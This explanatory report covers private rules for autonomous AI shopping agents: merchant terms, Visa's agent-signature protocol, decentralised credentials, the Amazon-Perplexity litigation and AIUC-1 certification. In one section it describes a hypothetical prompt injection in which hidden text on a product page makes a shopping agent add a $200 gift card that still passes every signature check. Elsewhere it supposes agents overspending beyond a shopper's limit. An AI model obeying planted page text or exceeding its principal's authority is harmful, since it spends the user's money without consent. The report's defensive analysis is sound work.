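# Private rules for autonomous AI agents: identity certification, suitability assessment and sandboxes

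## What are private rules for AI agents, and who makes them?

Private rules for AI agents are requirements that companies, insurers, standards bodies and industry associations write for software that acts on someone's behalf. They cover, for example, how the software must identify itself, which websites it may enter and how much it may spend. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through tools, accounts or other software, with limited human supervision. According to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), OpenAI launched its first agent, a browser-using program called Operator, in January 2025. By the end of May that year, Amazon's terms of use had a section on agents.

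### One purchase, five sets of rules

A shopper who wants a kettle from Amazon for no more than $40 can ask the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, to buy one. The assistant opens product pages, compares the kettles and goes to the checkout using the shopper's account.

Perplexity's rules apply before the assistant reaches the shop. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant needs both the user's direction and instructions from a server to run. A developer can write limits into such instructions and add approval checkpoints, so that the agent stops for the user's consent before it pays.

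Merchants also set rules, and Amazon's are unusually specific. Its *Conditions of Use* (2025) require every agent to give its name in the user agent string, a short label that a program sends with each page request. An agent may not imitate the rhythm of human typing or bypass a CAPTCHA. It must also answer truthfully when asked whether it is a computer, and leave when Amazon tells it to. Amazon announced similar requirements for its sellers' software in 2026. eBay's terms, quoted in PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI 'Buy-For-Me' Agents*, go further and forbid "buy-for-me agents" and any automated ordering without human review, unless eBay has given permission. OpenAI has that permission, according to MediaPost's *eBay Blocks 3rd-Party Agents, Eyes New Attribution Models*.

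Visa sets its own conditions for agents that use its payment network. In October 2025, it launched the Trusted Agent Protocol to help merchants tell a shopping agent from a malicious bot (Visa, 2025). On its developer site, Visa calls the specification the "official rulebook" for recognising an agent it has approved. The company also vets its AI partners and, according to *Security and Trust*, issues payment tokens that work only for one authorised agent.

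Many smaller shops use a web infrastructure firm such as Cloudflare to carry and filter the traffic to their sites, including requests from AI agents. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) explains that Cloudflare promotes a cryptographic signature instead of Amazon's text label because anyone can forge a label.

The insurer is the least visible of the five. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists insurance beside certification and identity checks as a way to reassure firms that deal with agents, and notes that an insurer might take on responsibility for some of an agent's actions. An insurer that covers Perplexity or the shop against a botched purchase can write conditions into the policy, which the shopper would probably never see. AIUC-1, a certification standard from a company that also arranges insurance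 for agents, links certification to insurance.

A statute comes in only after all this, and in the real dispute over Comet it was the first safeguard to fail. Perplexity had declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, and a similar Californian law, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Stockopedia reported that one of the appeal judges said at the hearing that the federal law was "not really built" to consider AI. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers,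 and Perplexity was unlikely to be liable under the federal law. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The judges ruled narrowly and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. So, at least for now, Amazon can still rely on its private rule but not on the public one, and the private rule now falls more on the shopper, who accepted the terms by using the site, than on the developer. Since 14 August 2026, Amazon has also sent most disputes with customers to individual arbitration. PPC Land points out that a dispute between Amazon and a shopper over an agent would therefore set no precedent.

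### The basic terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts software as an agent only if a language model runs in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again. Comet's assistant meets this definition. A script that looks up the kettle's price every morning does not, but Amazon's terms might well cover it, because they apply to any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. A shop that wants to control automated visitors has good reason to define them broadly.

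The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read this omission as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design, and an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Agents are subject to the law even without their own definition, and private rules do not exempt them. Contract, consumer and data protection law apply to the kettle purchase throughout.

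The shopper is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The word comes from the law of agency. In the definition Kolt quotes, an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another shall act for them and under their control, and the other consents. Software is not a legal person and cannot consent in that sense, so the term applies to AI agents by analogy. It identifies whose wishes the agent should follow, but not who is liable when the agent fails to follow them.

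A *standard* is a published set of requirements that many organisations can follow, and someone can check whether they do. One example is RFC 9421, an internet specification for signing web requests. Visa built its protocol on it, and any merchant can verify a signature made in that format. Amazon's rule about the text label is not a standard, because it applies only to Amazon's own shop.

*Assessment* is the check itself. A tester might send the shopping agent on two hundred errands, each with a price limit, and count how often it overspends. *Certification* is a statement that an issuer makes based on a check, and its value depends on what the issuer checked. A certificate that links the assistant to Perplexity gives a merchant no information about whether the assistant stays within a $40 limit. *Accreditation* is the approval of testers and certifiers by an accreditor, who does not examine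 the agent.

The choice of what to test also matters. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) object that most AI assurance examines the model, whereas results in use depend on who uses the system, with what access and under whose oversight. Even if the language model inside Comet passed every benchmark, the assistant could still buy the wrong kettle, because Perplexity's instructions, the browser tools and Amazon's page layout also affect what it does.

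### Why agents strain existing rules

AI agents don't fit well under most rules, which assume either a person, whom an employer can warn or dismiss, or a fixed program, which keeps behaving as it did when tested.

Speed is the plainest difficulty. A failure can spread through connected agents faster than a human can step in, Reid and colleagues warn, and reviewers who must approve decisions at machine pace soon have more than they can read. Protections designed for human customers can also misfire in the other direction. Agent purchases often look like the patterns that older fraud systems block, according to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, so an honest errand may fail at the till. (Visa sells the remedy, though the problem is plausible on its face.)

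Agents also work across organisations, and each organisation sees only its part. If the assistant buys a $90 kettle, the bank has a record of the $90 but perhaps not of the $40 limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes this gap. Reid and colleagues grade deployments by how much governance their agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may share a framework, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. A shop that built its checkout for people can wrongly believe it controls the whole system when a customer sends software that someone else governs.

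An agent's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Perplexity could replace the underlying model, or the agent could adapt through its stored memory, without any action by the shopper or the shop. Under EU law, the question is whether a change amounts to a "substantial modification" of the product. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. A kettle-buying assistant is not high-risk under the Act, but anyone who certifies it faces the same problem, because the certificate describes the agent as it was when tested.

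Some agents start other agents. The assistant might launch one helper to compare prices and another to fill in the delivery form. Each helper should generally have only part of the shopper's authority, yet agents tend to treat a request from another agent as already approved. Helpers may exist for only seconds, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter software, so a rule has to apply to some person or firm behind it. Copies of an agent also share its defects, so one design flaw can produce the same wrong purchase in thousands of accounts at once, which would be very unlikely with thousands of independent human shoppers.

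Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping an agent faithful, may not work on AI agents because of their speed, scale and opaque decision-making. Reid and colleagues are more measured, noting that narrow permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers all carry over from managing fallible people. The technology therefore needs fewer wholly new rules than its novelty suggests, and it needs them mostly where agents deal with parties they don't know.

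### Where the rule-makers get their power

A private body has no police, so the useful thing to know about each one is what it can withhold.

Payment networks, web infrastructure firms and large merchants control access. If they refuse an agent, the payment fails or the page does not load, without any court being involved. This is the most immediate of the private powers and the easiest for its owner to exploit. Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, and an agent that skips the sponsored listings threatens that income. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which say whom they work for. Perplexity calls the policy gatekeeping, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. Both positions have some merit. Asking agents to identify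 themselves is a modest demand that helps hold them accountable, but it also lets Amazon shut out competitors.

Card networks have a different interest, since they earn money when a purchase goes through, whether a person or an agent makes it. Payment companies are competing to shape AI shopping even while many consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money, reports Sataua (2026) in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*. Visa and Mastercard are also working together, with the payments company Ant International, on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, reports Adams (2026) in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*. The most valuable position in business payments is passing to whoever decides what the software may do, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

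An insurer can charge a firm more for cover, exclude agents from its policy or decline to insure it, but it cannot stop an agent from loading a page. The insurer's decisions matter to a firm whose clients or lenders insist on insurance, but a firm willing to carry the risk itself can ignore them.

Standards consortia work by technical consensus. Engineers from rival companies agree on a format, and others adopt it because a format that nobody else recognises is useless, a point Chan and colleagues make about identifiers for agents. Consensus alone has little force, because anyone is free to ignore the specification. It gains force when a body that controls access requires the specification, as Visa did by making RFC 9421 one of the conditions for recognition as a Visa-approved agent.

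Industry associations can write a code for their members and expel those who break it, but they have no power over developers who don't join. Banks might, for example, agree on what record of a shopper's instructions they expect to see before refunding a disputed purchase. Panellists at the November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify such instructions, according to PYMNTS.

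### Three arrangements with the state

In a *wholly private* arrangement, the same body writes the rule, applies it and can change it. Visa's protocol and the terms of Amazon and eBay are examples. The state still has a role because courts enforce contracts, but no public authority approved the rules' content.

In a *state-guided* arrangement, a public authority sets the aim and a private body works out the detail. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards that turn the AI Act's general requirements into specifications for areas such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. They were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026. Neither the Act nor the draft standards use "agent" as a category. Nannini and colleagues cite a forecast by The Future Society, a policy non-profit, that the standards will probably not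 fully cover the risks from agents.

In a *state-licensed* arrangement, a public authority approves private assessors and can withdraw its approval. Proposals for independent verification organisations follow this pattern. These private bodies would check AI systems under a public licence.

The difference affects where someone harmed by a rule can seek help. A developer shut out by a merchant can complain to the merchant or try the courts, while one who fails a licensed assessor's review can also go to the authority that issued the licence.

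### Three instruments

Rule-makers in all three arrangements use the same instruments. *Identity certification* establishes who is acting by linking an agent to a known developer, operator or principal. A *suitability assessment* checks whether a particular agent is fit for a particular job. A *sandbox* is an isolated or supervised setting for testing how an agent behaves.

"Suitability assessment" is a descriptive label that few schemes use. Reid and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean establishing that a system is fit for purpose, both at deployment and afterwards. The US standards agency NIST uses "test, evaluation, validation, and verification". EU product law uses "conformity assessment", which means checking whether a product meets legal requirements and so only partly overlaps with checking whether it is fit for a job.

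## How does an agent prove who it is and whom it acts for?

A shop that asks an agent to identify itself may want to know which software is calling, who built or runs it, which person it is buying for, or what that person has allowed. People call all four "identity". In the kettle purchase, the four answers would be Comet's assistant, Perplexity, a particular shopper, and one kettle for no more than $40.

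Some of these answers can be true while others are false. Perplexity may really run the assistant that reaches the checkout with a kettle, but the shopper may have asked only for a price comparison. A shop that knows which software and company it is dealing with has someone to complain to, but it still can't tell whether the shopper wants to buy the kettle.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, distinguishes three things that "which software" can mean: the trained model, the agent that a developer configures from it with instructions and tools, and the running copy of that agent on a particular machine. Thousands of running copies can share one configuration, and two firms can build different agents on the same model. The survey treats authority received from a person or organisation as a further type of identity, which any of the three can carry.

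Many agents have no identity of their own. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that give anyone who holds them access to a service. Consumers also share their own identity with an agent when they give it their password. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August 2026, two of the agency's identity specialists argue that sharing passwords this way destroys accountability, because the service can't tell the agent from the person. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

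Another weakness of passwords and API keys is that the agent has to send the secret to use it, so anyone who intercepts it or finds it in a log can use it too.

### A signature that a stranger can check

Public-key signatures let an agent prove it holds a secret without sending it. The developer generates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The agent's software signs each message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

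Ed25519, the scheme in Cloudflare's published example, shows why this works. Multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. Everyone starts from the same public point, B. The developer picks a secret number a and publishes A = a·B as the public key.

To sign a message m, the software derives a one-off secret number r and computes R = r·B. It then computes k from R, A and m with a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. Finally, it calculates S = r + k·a (the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed large number). The signature is the pair R and S.

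The shop has R, S, A and the message, so it can compute k. It then tests whether S·B = R + k·A. A genuine signature passes because S·B equals r·B + k·a·B. The shop never learns a or r. If someone alters one character of the message, k changes and the test fails. Without a, nobody can find a new S that passes the test.

The shop learns from this only that someone with access to the private key signed the message. The equation contains no company name, so the shop needs a trusted party to confirm that the key belongs to Perplexity. Most of the disagreement about agent identity is about who that party should be.

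### One signed request and seven checks

Web Bot Auth is Cloudflare's proposal for attaching such signatures to ordinary web requests. According to Lohe and Allen's Cloudflare blog post *Securing agentic commerce*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on it, and American Express plans to do so too.

If Perplexity wanted Visa to recognise its agent, it would first register the agent, whose public key would go into a directory at a known web address. Visa and Mastercard each run their own directory, at least to begin with, so a developer who wants both networks to recognise an agent has to register it with both.

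The assistant could then send a signed request for the kettle's product page. Lohe and Allen give a sample signed request with the following fields.

| Field | Value in the sample | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed parts | Site name and page path | Tie the signature to one page of one shop |
| created | 1735689600 | Start of validity, midnight UTC on 1 January 2025 |
| expires | 1735693200 | End of validity, 3,600 seconds later |
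| keyid | A string beginning "poqkLG" | Identifies the public key to fetch |
| alg | Ed25519 | Names the signature scheme |
| nonce | A long string | Makes the request unique |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Marks what the signature is for |

Cloudflare then runs seven checks on the shop's behalf:

1. It confirms that the request has both signature headers, one for the fields above and one for the signature.
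2. It reads the key's identifier and finds the public key, either in its own cache or in the directory.
3. It confirms that the current time falls between the "created" and "expires" times.
4. It looks for the nonce among those it has recently seen, and rejects a repeat.
5. It checks the tag, which should be "agent-browser-auth" for browsing or "agent-payer-auth" for paying.
6. It rebuilds the exact text that the agent should have signed.
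7. It verifies the signature on that text with the public key.

Suppose a thief copies a valid request and resends it twenty minutes later. The copy passes the time check because the signature is valid for an hour, and it passes the signature check because it is identical to the original. Only the nonce check stops it. After the hour is over, the time check alone stops the copy, so Cloudflare doesn't have to store nonces forever.

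The thief could try to get past the earlier checks by giving the copy a fresh nonce or a later expiry time, but the signature covers both fields, so it would no longer match. The signature also covers the shop's name, so the copy would fail at another shop. A shop that verifies signatures without Cloudflare's help has to keep its own list of nonces. Otherwise, a copied request will work until the hour runs out.

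The sample's tag is "web-bot-auth", which the tag check would reject if Cloudflare applied its own published rule. The most likely explanation is that the sample shows the general Web Bot Auth format, since Lohe and Allen describe the browsing and paying tags as something the card networks' protocols add. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the guide to its sample code, confirms that each signature is specific to browsing or payment but doesn't name the tags. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* refers developers to the full specification for the required fields, and they should take the tags from there too. A wrong tag matters because a shop may let any registered agent browse but be stricter about which ones can pay.

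Cloudflare's sample also has no field that identifies a cardholder, although Lohe and Allen present it as verifying that the agent may browse for "a specific Visa cardholder". Visa's protocol handles customer information separately. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an approved agent sends its purpose (browsing or buying), data showing whether the customer already has an account with the shop, and optional payment details. With the customer's consent, these data can include an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a stored card. Visa's sample-code guide puts them in the parameters at the end of the web address, which the signature in Cloudflare's sample doesn't cover, so they need separate protection. Visa's getting-started guide mentions further signatures for recognising the consumer and for payment.

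### Getting into the directory

The seven checks can show that a request was signed with a key in Visa's directory. The strength of that evidence depends on what Visa did before it added the key.

To get Visa's approval, a developer has to register the agent and supply a public key. Digital Transactions, a payments trade magazine, reports that agents join through Visa Intelligent Commerce, the company's programme for AI shopping, and that Visa also vets its AI partners. Visa's two developer guides explain how a merchant can recognise an approved agent, but not what the developer must show to win approval. They also don't specify whether Visa examines only the company or also tests the agent, or whether it checks again when the developer replaces the underlying model. Lohe and Allen say only that agents must register. Visa may well give applicants the full criteria, but a merchant who relies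 on these guides won't know what they are.

That would matter less if every merchant decided for itself whether to admit each agent. Cloudflare plans to make these decisions unnecessary with a ready-made rule that lets all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot defences. The rule is convenient for a small shop with no security staff, but it also lets the card networks decide which agents get in, which increases their market power.

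Key withdrawal is another weak point. If someone steals an agent's private key, the card network can remove the matching public key from its directory. It might also do this to punish a developer. But Cloudflare checks the directory only if it has no cached copy of the key, so a withdrawn key could keep working until Cloudflare refreshes its cache. Lohe and Allen don't say how often it does so.

Despite these doubts, a register is better than an agent's own description of itself. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find and call one another, an operator lists its agent's name, skills and login requirements in a file called an "Agent Card". The operator can sign the card so that others can detect tampering. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party confirms the card's contents, so a dishonest operator can publish false information.

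### Credentials that don't depend on a card network

An agent that books a doctor's appointment or files a planning application has no obvious reason to register with Visa. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, is developing a more general framework called KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System). The identity verification company Vouched donated the framework to the foundation in March 2026, when it was called MCP-I.

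KYA-OS combines two existing web standards. A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder controls with a cryptographic key and that requires no account at a central provider. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about its holder, who can store it in a digital wallet and show it to anyone. In the kettle purchase, the shopper could issue the assistant a credential, tied to its identifier, that permits it to buy one kettle for up to $40. The shop could check the credential even if it had never dealt with the shopper or the assistant before. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) reports early demonstrations in which shops could verify the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission.

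The KYA-OS framework has three levels. Level 1 accepts the login tokens that companies already use. Level 2 adds full verification of decentralised identifiers, delegation through credentials and support for revocation. Level 3 adds permanent audit records and management of an agent's identity over its whole life. A vendor that meets only Level 1 could truthfully advertise support for KYA-OS while offering little of what makes the framework distinctive.

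Decentralisation also only partly solves the problem of trusting a stranger. A fraudster can quickly create a new identifier and produce valid signatures with it. The shop therefore still needs an issuer whose credentials it trusts, although it can choose among several instead of accepting the one that runs the payment network.

Company registers are one possible source of that trust. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) among the organisations building ways to verify agents. GLEIF oversees the Legal Entity Identifier system, which uses 20-character codes to identify companies in a public database. A credential tied to such a code would connect an agent's key to a company with a legal name and an address, which a shop needs to send a bill or serve legal papers.

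For the question of who runs the agent, this is stronger evidence than a bare decentralised identifier. It is weaker elsewhere. A private shopper has no such code, nor does a hobbyist who writes an agent at home, and a dishonest company can be properly registered. The approaches can also work together, since a KYA-OS credential could include a company's code and a card network could ask for one at registration. (Some governments keep registers of AI services too.)

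### Proving that the shopper agreed

According to Visa's sample-code guide, a merchant can verify both that an agent is legitimate and that it "has the user's permission to act". A signature made with the agent's key can't prove permission by itself, because the agent's software makes that signature. The merchant has only the developer's word that the user gave permission, plus whatever confidence Visa's approval adds, so better evidence has to come from the user.

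The usual tool for delegating access online is OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users choose whether to let an app see their calendar. When the user clicks "allow", the service gives the app a token with limited powers. Otsuka and colleagues identify two assumptions in this design that agents break: that the user is present to consent, and that one app calls one service. An agent may act hours later and call several services in a row. Developers often work around this by letting the agent reuse the user's own token, but then the service can't distinguish the agent from the user.

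An "on-behalf-of" token fixes that fault. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the login server issues a new token that lists the user and the agent in separate fields. The shop's records would then show that Comet's assistant placed the order for the shopper. The OpenID Foundation maintains some of these login standards, and its white paper *The new frontier of authorization, authentication, and security* (South, 2025) still counts delegated authority among the unsolved long-term problems.

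If the agent needs fresh permission while the shopper is away, the login provider can send a prompt to the shopper's phone. This works for the occasional large purchase, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that it doesn't work for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps. NIST's specialists add that people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login requests until they approve one.

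Payments need more detail than a general permission, because a bank settling a dispute over a $90 kettle wants to know what the shopper asked for, at what price and until when. Two proposals aim to record these details. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) extends A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, so that agents can make payments with verifiable authorisation. Mastercard developed its Verifiable Intent framework with Google to work alongside AP2. It is meant to let users authorise and control what agents do for them, and to give everyone in the payment chain the same record of what the user wanted.

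In the simplest version of such a record, the shopper's phone would sign a statement that names the assistant's key, one kettle, a limit of $40 and a deadline of Friday. The assistant would present the statement at checkout, where the shop and the bank could each verify the shopper's signature and compare the terms with the order. A $90 purchase would fail this check, and if it went through anyway, the bank would have the $40 limit on record.

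But somebody has to turn the shopper's wishes into those terms. "A decent kettle for about forty dollars" contains a judgement that no price field can capture, and if the assistant drafts the statement, the shopper may approve a poor translation. A signed record settles what the shopper approved, but people can still dispute what the shopper meant.

In April 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed their proposals to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) divided the work between two groups. Its existing payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is turning these proposals into specifications for purchases by agents. A new group on agentic authentication is addressing the wider problem of how people can let agents log in for them without handing over passwords. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from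 Amazon, Google and Okta. Companies that want to send agents are therefore writing the rules with some of the companies that want to control agents' access, including Amazon.

In May 2026, the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* listed no finished specifications. The authentication group planned to produce technical extensions, profiles, architectural frameworks and best practices, and a second group planned to produce payment specifications. In August, NIST's specialists described FIDO's work on authenticators for agents as "still in early phases".

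### Where the standards run out

NIST's work started with companies that run agents on their own systems. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked industry basic questions, including how AI agents differ from other software agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the planned project does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, although NIST may add them later. The project's initial scope therefore excludes cases such as a shop receiving a stranger's shopping agent.

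Advice on agent identity inside a company is fairly settled. NIST's August post recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, valid only for a particular service, and tokens that work only for a sender who can prove it holds a key. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) likewise proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity linked to claims that others can verify. In October, NIST followed its August post on common mistakes with one on the principles of good design, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

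SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running software, already follows much of this advice. Before a program receives a certificate, an identity service on the same machine checks facts such as which software image it came from and which account it runs under, so another program on that machine can't get the same certificate just by asking. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production. However, the method requires a company to control the machines involved, which a shop can't do when the agent runs on a shopper's laptop. NIST's specialists accept that consumer agents are harder, and conclude that safe delegation must also be easy, or people will keep sharing passwords.

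Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts, regulations and guidelines against what agents need. They judged only one entry, SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work, ready for production, and it covers identity but not permissions. They rated five others, including OAuth and MCP, as partial solutions. SAML, an older standard for logging in to several services at once, failed because it assumes a person is using a browser. In the most ambitious draft for agents, the security considerations section was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

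The survey's conclusion lists five gaps: verifying what a user meant, holding someone accountable when agents delegate to other agents, protecting the integrity of an agent's identity, making governance transparent and enforcing it properly, and keeping the whole system sustainable to run. The delegation gap is the easiest to see in the kettle purchase. When the assistant passes work to its helpers, the shop should be able to trace the order back to the shopper and confirm that no helper gained extra authority. No production-ready standard lets every service along the chain check this. Widely used tokens don't carry a verifiable chain of delegation, and services describe permissions in different words, so a program can't reliably tell whether one permission is narrower than another.

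In their survey, Otsuka and colleagues think that identity for agents needs a fresh design and that engineering effort alone won't close the gaps. NIST's specialists regard most of the problems as familiar and want to build on existing standards. They cite work on Transaction Tokens, for example, which would carry the limits of an authorisation along a chain of calls. On delegation, NIST's view seems more convincing, because standards bodies eventually agree on things like a common token format and a shared vocabulary. However, no token format will solve the separate problem of verifying what a user meant.

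### A hijacked agent still signs correctly

A dishonest seller could hide a line of text on the kettle's product page that instructs any AI agent to add a $200 gift card to the order. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants commands in material an agent reads. If the assistant's model follows the instruction, the software around it will sign the request for the gift card just as it would sign the one for the kettle. The key is in the directory, the nonce is new, the time and tag are right, and the request passes all seven checks.

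Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, and not its content, meaning the model, its instructions and the reason for its next action. Visa's wording can obscure this. Its sample-code guide offers merchants a way to "Cryptographically Verify Agent Intent", but intent in this protocol means only whether the agent has come to browse or to pay.

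Tying the credential more closely to the software helps in some cases. One framework in the survey includes a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity record, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. A shop could then detect that a developer had quietly swapped the model. It would not detect the gift card attack, because that attack changes only what the model reads, not its parameters.

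The shopper's signed limit is a better defence. If it allows only a kettle costing up to $40 and hidden text makes the assistant order a $200 gift card, the bank could refuse the payment without knowing about the attack. But the limit doesn't help if the hidden text steers the assistant to a shoddy $39 kettle from the same seller, because the order matches the shopper's terms and every signature is valid.

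## What does an agent certificate vouch for?

A shop can verify every signature on an order without knowing whether the agent picks suitable kettles, obeys hidden text on a web page or leaks the shopper's address. A product certificate offers some evidence of this. Its issuer states that a specified agent met a published standard at a given time, so a buyer needs to know which agent the issuer examined, what the standard required and when the examination took place.

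The clearest example is AIUC-1, the insurance-linked standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). It wrote the standard mainly for businesses that buy agents from software vendors, so a shop's agent is a more typical candidate than a consumer's shopping assistant. Suppose the kettle arrives broken, and the shop handles refunds with an agent it bought from a vendor.

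### From scope to certificate

The vendor first chooses what to submit for certification. According to Fini, a company that sells customer service agents, this means choosing an agent, the channels it works through, the data it can access and what it is allowed to do. The vendor of the refund agent might include the chat version and refunds of up to $100, but leave out the telephone version.

AIUC's staff then look for gaps between the standard and the vendor's policies, documentation and safeguards, according to Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. The vendor closes the gaps before the formal tests start. An accredited audit firm gathers evidence about the vendor's controls. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs.

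AIUC runs the technical tests itself. In July 2026 it sent the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, a *Response to Consultation* that uses an unauthorised refund as a hypothetical example. The vendor shows that it has restricted the agent to approved payment tools, limited the rate or size of transactions and logged every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent act without authority, open restricted data or take decisions outside its job. The final report records what counted as a pass, what went wrong, and what the vendor fixed and retested.

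Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear says the auditor does, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article from the voice AI company ElevenLabs. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment materials. AIUC's description of its own scheme is the better evidence. By that description, the audit firm supplies findings and AIUC decides whether the agent passes.

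The process usually takes four to eight weeks. Afterwards AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year.

### What the standard requires

AIUC attached the July 2026 text of the standard to its submission. It contains 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data; keep one customer's data from another |
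| Security | 10 | Test resistance to prompt injection; block actions beyond the agent's authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts and unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; name who approves changes; keep logs |
| Society | 2 | Guard against help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

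Limebear counts 130 controls beneath these requirements, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Which of them apply depends on what the agent can do.

Only six of the 51 requirements call for tests by a third party. These tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks, tool calls and invented facts. The tester must repeat each one at least every three months. The other 45 requirements concern safeguards, policies, plans and records. Some are technical, and an auditor can inspect them in the code, but others need little more than a document.

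In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the Safety and Society domains, where he thinks documentation alone can be enough. The text of the standard supports his warning about Society. A vendor may "implement or document" its guardrails against misuse, and the main evidence is the results of tests run by the underlying model's developer. His warning fits Safety less well, because three of that domain's twelve requirements call for outside tests.

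Some protections that a buyer might expect are optional. The vendor can choose whether a person must approve sensitive actions, whether the software flags high-risk outputs for human review, and whether users can pause or stop the agent. A certified refund agent could therefore issue refunds within its limits without staff approving any of them. A unique cryptographic identity for each agent is also optional. Without one, the shop cannot easily confirm that it is running the software AIUC tested.

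The 2026 text also has rules for agents that write code. Vendors should steer these agents towards safe practices, such as using established login libraries and writing database queries that an attacker can't tamper with. Vendors should also check that any software package the agent recommends really exists, because models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register one of these names and publish malicious code under it. Finally, vendors should scan what users paste in for passwords and access keys, keep such secrets out of the code that the agent produces, and store users' credentials securely.

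These rules are concrete enough for a programmer to apply and an auditor to check. The standard has separate outside tests for invented facts and tool calls, but not for generated code. AIUC could test for insecure code as a customer-defined risk, so a buyer of a coding agent should ask whether it did.

### Thousands of tests, few published results

Vendors advertise how many tests their agents went through. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The reported figure for UiPath, which sells business automation software, is more than 2,000 scenarios. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 for aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed.

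These differences don't rank the three products, because AIUC fits its tests to what each agent does. A voice agent faces tests that a text-based one doesn't need, and a larger number of tests may reflect only a larger product.

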